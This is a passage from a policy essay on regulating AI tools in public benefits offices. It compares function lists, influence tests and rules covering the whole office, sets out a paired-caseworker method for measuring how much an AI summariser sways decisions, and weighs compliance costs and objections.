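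| Who has to prove what? | The authority, that the use is listed | The provider, that a condition applies | Whoever the law names | The authority, that the office decides claims |

The last row matters most for the influence test, because hardly anyone has evidence of influence. Suppose 1,000 offices use summarisers and none has run a trial. Regardless of how much the summaries sway anyone, the law covers almost none of the offices if claimants have to prove influence, and all of them if offices have to disprove it.

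The burden of proof also affects whether anyone investigates a system's effects. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules for advanced models that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because such rules give developers a reason not to look for them. Similarly, an office that had to comply only if someone proved its summariser influential would have a reason not to run a trial. If the office had to comply unless it proved the summariser was not influential, it could avoid compliance only by running a trial.

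But an office or vendor that runs its own trial can choose easy files and experienced caseworkers, and can tell the caseworkers they are being watched. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this "risk hacking". They warn that providers and deployers who control how risk is measured could get their systems classified too low. They also note that the Commission has published no method for calculating risk under the Act.

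### Measuring a decision that nobody made

Tool B influenced a refusal if the caseworker would have granted the claim without it. Influence is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances, so nobody can observe it for a single claim. But an office can compare decisions made with and without the tool across many claims.

An effects-based test first has to define what would happen without the tool. Caseworkers without tool B might read all sixty pages of the file, or they might read a clerk's summary that omits the same facts as the tool. The full file is the better baseline for deciding scope, because the claimant is entitled to a decision on her evidence, though the clerk's summary is more useful for deciding whether to buy the tool.

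One way to estimate influence is to give each of a set of closed files to four caseworkers, two with the summary and two without. Caseworkers disagree even when they read the same material, so the office has to separate ordinary disagreement from the tool's effect. Suppose a caseworker without the summary grants a particular claim with probability *q*, and one with the summary grants it with probability *r*. Then:

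- two caseworkers without the summary disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*);
- two caseworkers with the summary disagree with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*);
- a mixed pair disagrees with probability *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*).

Subtracting the average of the two matched-pair rates from the mixed-pair rate gives exactly (*r* − *q*)², the square of the tool's effect on that claim. Squaring is useful because a summary can help some claimants and hurt others.

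Suppose every file is borderline, so *q* is 50%, and the summary raises the chance of a grant to 70% for half the claimants and lowers it to 30% for the rest. The overall grant rate stays at 50%, so comparing grant rates would miss the effect. Pairs without the summary disagree 50% of the time and pairs with it 42%, an average of 46%. Mixed pairs disagree 50% of the time, which is 0.04 above that average. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, the 20-point shift.

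An office would need about 1,000 such files, or 4,000 decisions, for an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 15,000 files. The method can therefore find large effects on borderline claims but will miss small ones. If the office can predict who will lose, it needs far fewer decisions, because it can compare grant rates within that group. About 100 borderline decisions with the summary and 100 without would usually reveal a 20-point fall.

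Measuring Tool D's effect on refusals requires no experiment if staff investigate every claim that scores at or above a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70. Claims scoring 69 and 70 are nearly alike, but staff investigate only those scoring 70. If the office refuses 18% of claims just below the cut-off and 30% of those just above it, the flag raises the refusal rate by about 12 percentage points. This doesn't show that the flag is harmful, since some of the extra refusals may be correct. The estimate also holds only near the cut-off, and a vendor could make it impossible by replacing the score with a list of "points to check".

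The Home Office could also use a cheaper method, showing officials the summary only after they have decided. This probably underestimates the summary's influence, because summaries swayed the shoppers in *First Impressions* less when they came last, and officials who have read the file already know what the summary leaves out.

A large agency could instead withhold the summary from a random one in twenty live claims for as long as it uses the model. This would keep the estimate current as the vendor updates the model and staff come to trust it.

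Under either method, lawmakers have to decide how much influence is material. The number of people affected is a better measure than the percentage of decisions, which would treat a small office and a national agency alike.

The results also depend on the office using the tool. A provider can run a trial on closed files before selling tool B, but caseworkers at the next office may have tighter quotas and open fewer files. An influence test therefore works better as a duty on the office than as a way for the provider to classify its product.

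### The case for covering the whole office

Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules work better than entity-based rules in finance when the activity itself can go wrong, whoever performs it, and regulators can control it without considering the firm's other business. They favour entity-based rules when the danger comes from a combination of activities inside one organisation, as in a fund that borrows heavily and promises quick withdrawals.

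Wrongful refusals can also result from a combination of steps. Tool A misfiles a consultant's letter, tool B summarises what is left, a caseworker with a quota doesn't open the file, and tool C writes a confident explanation. Each tool might pass if tested separately. An inspector with authority over the whole office could follow the claim through every step.

This extends the principle beyond its original purpose. Borio and colleagues write about firms whose failure would damage the financial system, whereas a benefits office can refuse valid claims for years without failing.

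Entity-based rules also avoid arguments about where one system ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a rule triggered by new models has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. A benefits office has the same difficulty when a vendor updates its summariser every month. Under an entity-based rule, a developer could report at regular intervals on everything it runs. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for assuming that a system has clear boundaries when an organisation starts to use it, an assumption that poorly fits AI agents that call on other tools as they work.

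A company could try to escape an entity-based rule by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such structures, for instance by asking who controls a bank, and that so few companies develop the most advanced models that a split would be obvious. A benefits office is more likely to outsource work than to split up. The AI Act's list covers systems used "on behalf of" public authorities, which under the Commission's draft includes a private firm to which an authority delegates the work. A rule covering the whole office would need the same wording.

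It would also need a sensible limit on how much of an organization it covers. Borio and colleagues suggest that large technology companies could put their financial business into a separate subsidiary, so that financial rules don't spread to everything else they do. Similarly, a city council could apply the rule to its claims division but not its parks department.

The rule would still miss other organisations that make similar decisions, such as a private insurer that assesses back injuries. Banks have long complained about this kind of uneven treatment. BIS's *Regulating fintech* says the industry first proposed the slogan "same activity, same regulation", partly to stop technology companies gaining an advantage from lighter rules. Borio and colleagues find the slogan imprecise, and argue that even activity-based rules may need to be stricter for a firm that dominates an activity.

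A regulator may not be able to find out what happens inside an organisation that the law covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws on the most advanced AI, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. But the law doesn't define when internal use is "extensive" enough to count, has no register of the developers it covers, and gives nobody the job of verifying the summaries. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to exercise oversight but can only compel that information through oversight.

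A benefits office is easier to inspect than an AI company because it is a public body with auditors. But an entity-based rule on its own would produce little more than a longer list of tools. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise treats entity-based governance as a foundation that needs more targeted rules as well. It warns that this approach works poorly where responsibility is spread across many organisations, and that licensing requirements may favour established companies.

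Borio and colleagues recommend using both approaches. For example, regulators can limit the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house and also set the bank's overall capital requirement. In *Regulating Entities and Activities*, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz also treat the two as complementary.

### Mixed designs

Lawmakers could keep the function list and add an anti-circumvention rule that covers any tool that replaces a listed one, if staff go on making much the same decisions. This would cover tool D's successor, the summary that ends with "points to check", and an inspector could use release notes and refusal rates as evidence. As the dispute over nonbank banks showed, the wording would have to extend the law's scope explicitly. The rule would not cover a summariser built from scratch, because there would be no predecessor to compare it with, so tool B needs a different safeguard.

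The EU chose registration as its safeguard, and lawmakers kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected to removing it, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shortened registration entries weaken the safeguard and will make tools harder to track across countries.

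Each office that uses an exempt tool could add two figures a year that the provider doesn't have: how many claims the tool was used on, and how often staff opened the documents behind its output. An association of claimants could then see, for example, that one office opens the documents for 80% of claims and another for 10%.

Those figures require records, so the software could mark each summary as AI-written, keep the version the caseworker saw (much as police in California must keep AI drafts), and log which documents the caseworker opened and for how long.

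Such records would also let a regulator compare appeal outcomes. Suppose claimants win 30% of appeals against decisions that relied on an AI summary and 22% of appeals against other decisions. That gap could give an authority the "sufficient reason" it needs under the AI Act to evaluate an exempt system. It wouldn't prove that the summaries were at fault, because staff might use them for the longest and hardest files.

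Record-keeping can become a formality. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, discusses the risk of "symbolic compliance", in which organisations adopt the required documents and committees without changing what they do. Caseworkers who know that the software counts opened files may open every document and read none. Logs of the time they spend are harder to fake, and a comparison of decisions made with and without the summary is harder still.

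The EU already reviews its rules periodically, but not individual exemptions. The Commission must consider each year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing, and it can add or modify the conditions for the exemption without new legislation from the Parliament and Council. That could close a gap faster than Congress closed the nonbank bank loophole, which took seven years.

It would not reveal that caseworkers had stopped opening the file. An exemption could expire every two years unless the provider renewed it with its customers' records. This would address the weakness Kwon and Casper find in assessments made at a single point in time. The expiry date would also apply to tools whose use had changed without any change to the software.

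Light duties for everything upstream of a decision would make it matter less where the remaining line is drawn. Any tool whose output a caseworker can see before deciding would need a log, a stored copy of its output and an explanation for any claimant who asks what it did. As in the model of firms leaving regulation, the vendor would save less by relabelling its product. Of the five additions, this one helps most with tool B, because it applies even if nobody can say whether a summary is preparatory. It does little about a summariser that is consistently bad, since a log records errors without preventing them.

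### Objections to a mixed system

If an office has 60 AI tools and spends ten hours a year on the paperwork for each, at €50 an hour, these duties cost it €30,000 a year, most of it for tools that harm nobody. The office could avoid much of this cost by limiting the duties to tools whose output reaches a caseworker before the decision, and by having the software log automatically. If ten tools remained, the paperwork would cost €5,000.

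Keeping every draft also creates a privacy risk, because the drafts contain claimants' medical details and someone could leak them. Deleting them after the appeal deadline would reduce that risk but also limit what researchers could learn.

The duties might also discourage offices from adopting helpful tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compliance burdens move decisions about AI to senior managers, whereas new general-purpose technologies spread best when many people can experiment with them. An office that avoids tool B to escape paperwork may rely on clerks who omit more than the tool does. Heavy rules could push staff towards assistants that their managers don't know about, as happened at West Midlands Police.

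This objection is strong against applying the full high-risk duties to every tool in the office, but weaker against requiring logs and registration, since neither requires anyone's permission before staff start using a tool. The rules could let an office register a tool late without a penalty, because a regulator gains more from learning about the tool than from a fine.

The hardest objection to an influence test is that someone has to use discretion to choose the baseline, the sample and the amount of influence that counts. A regulator could change those choices whenever a new government arrived, so offices could not plan around them. The SEC withdrew its proposal on influential technology after control of the commission changed.

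But Gasiola and colleagues argue that the choice of method is political, and that if regulators don't make it, providers will make it in their own interest. Lawmakers can limit a regulator's discretion by requiring it to publish the method in advance, use the same one for every vendor, and let an office contest the result with its own trial.

If the regulator published the method, vendors could design their software to pass the test. The regulator could keep the test files secret and draw new ones each time, so that vendors couldn't prepare their software for particular claims. A vendor could still design summaries that led caseworkers to the decisions they would have made from the file, but that would be a real improvement.
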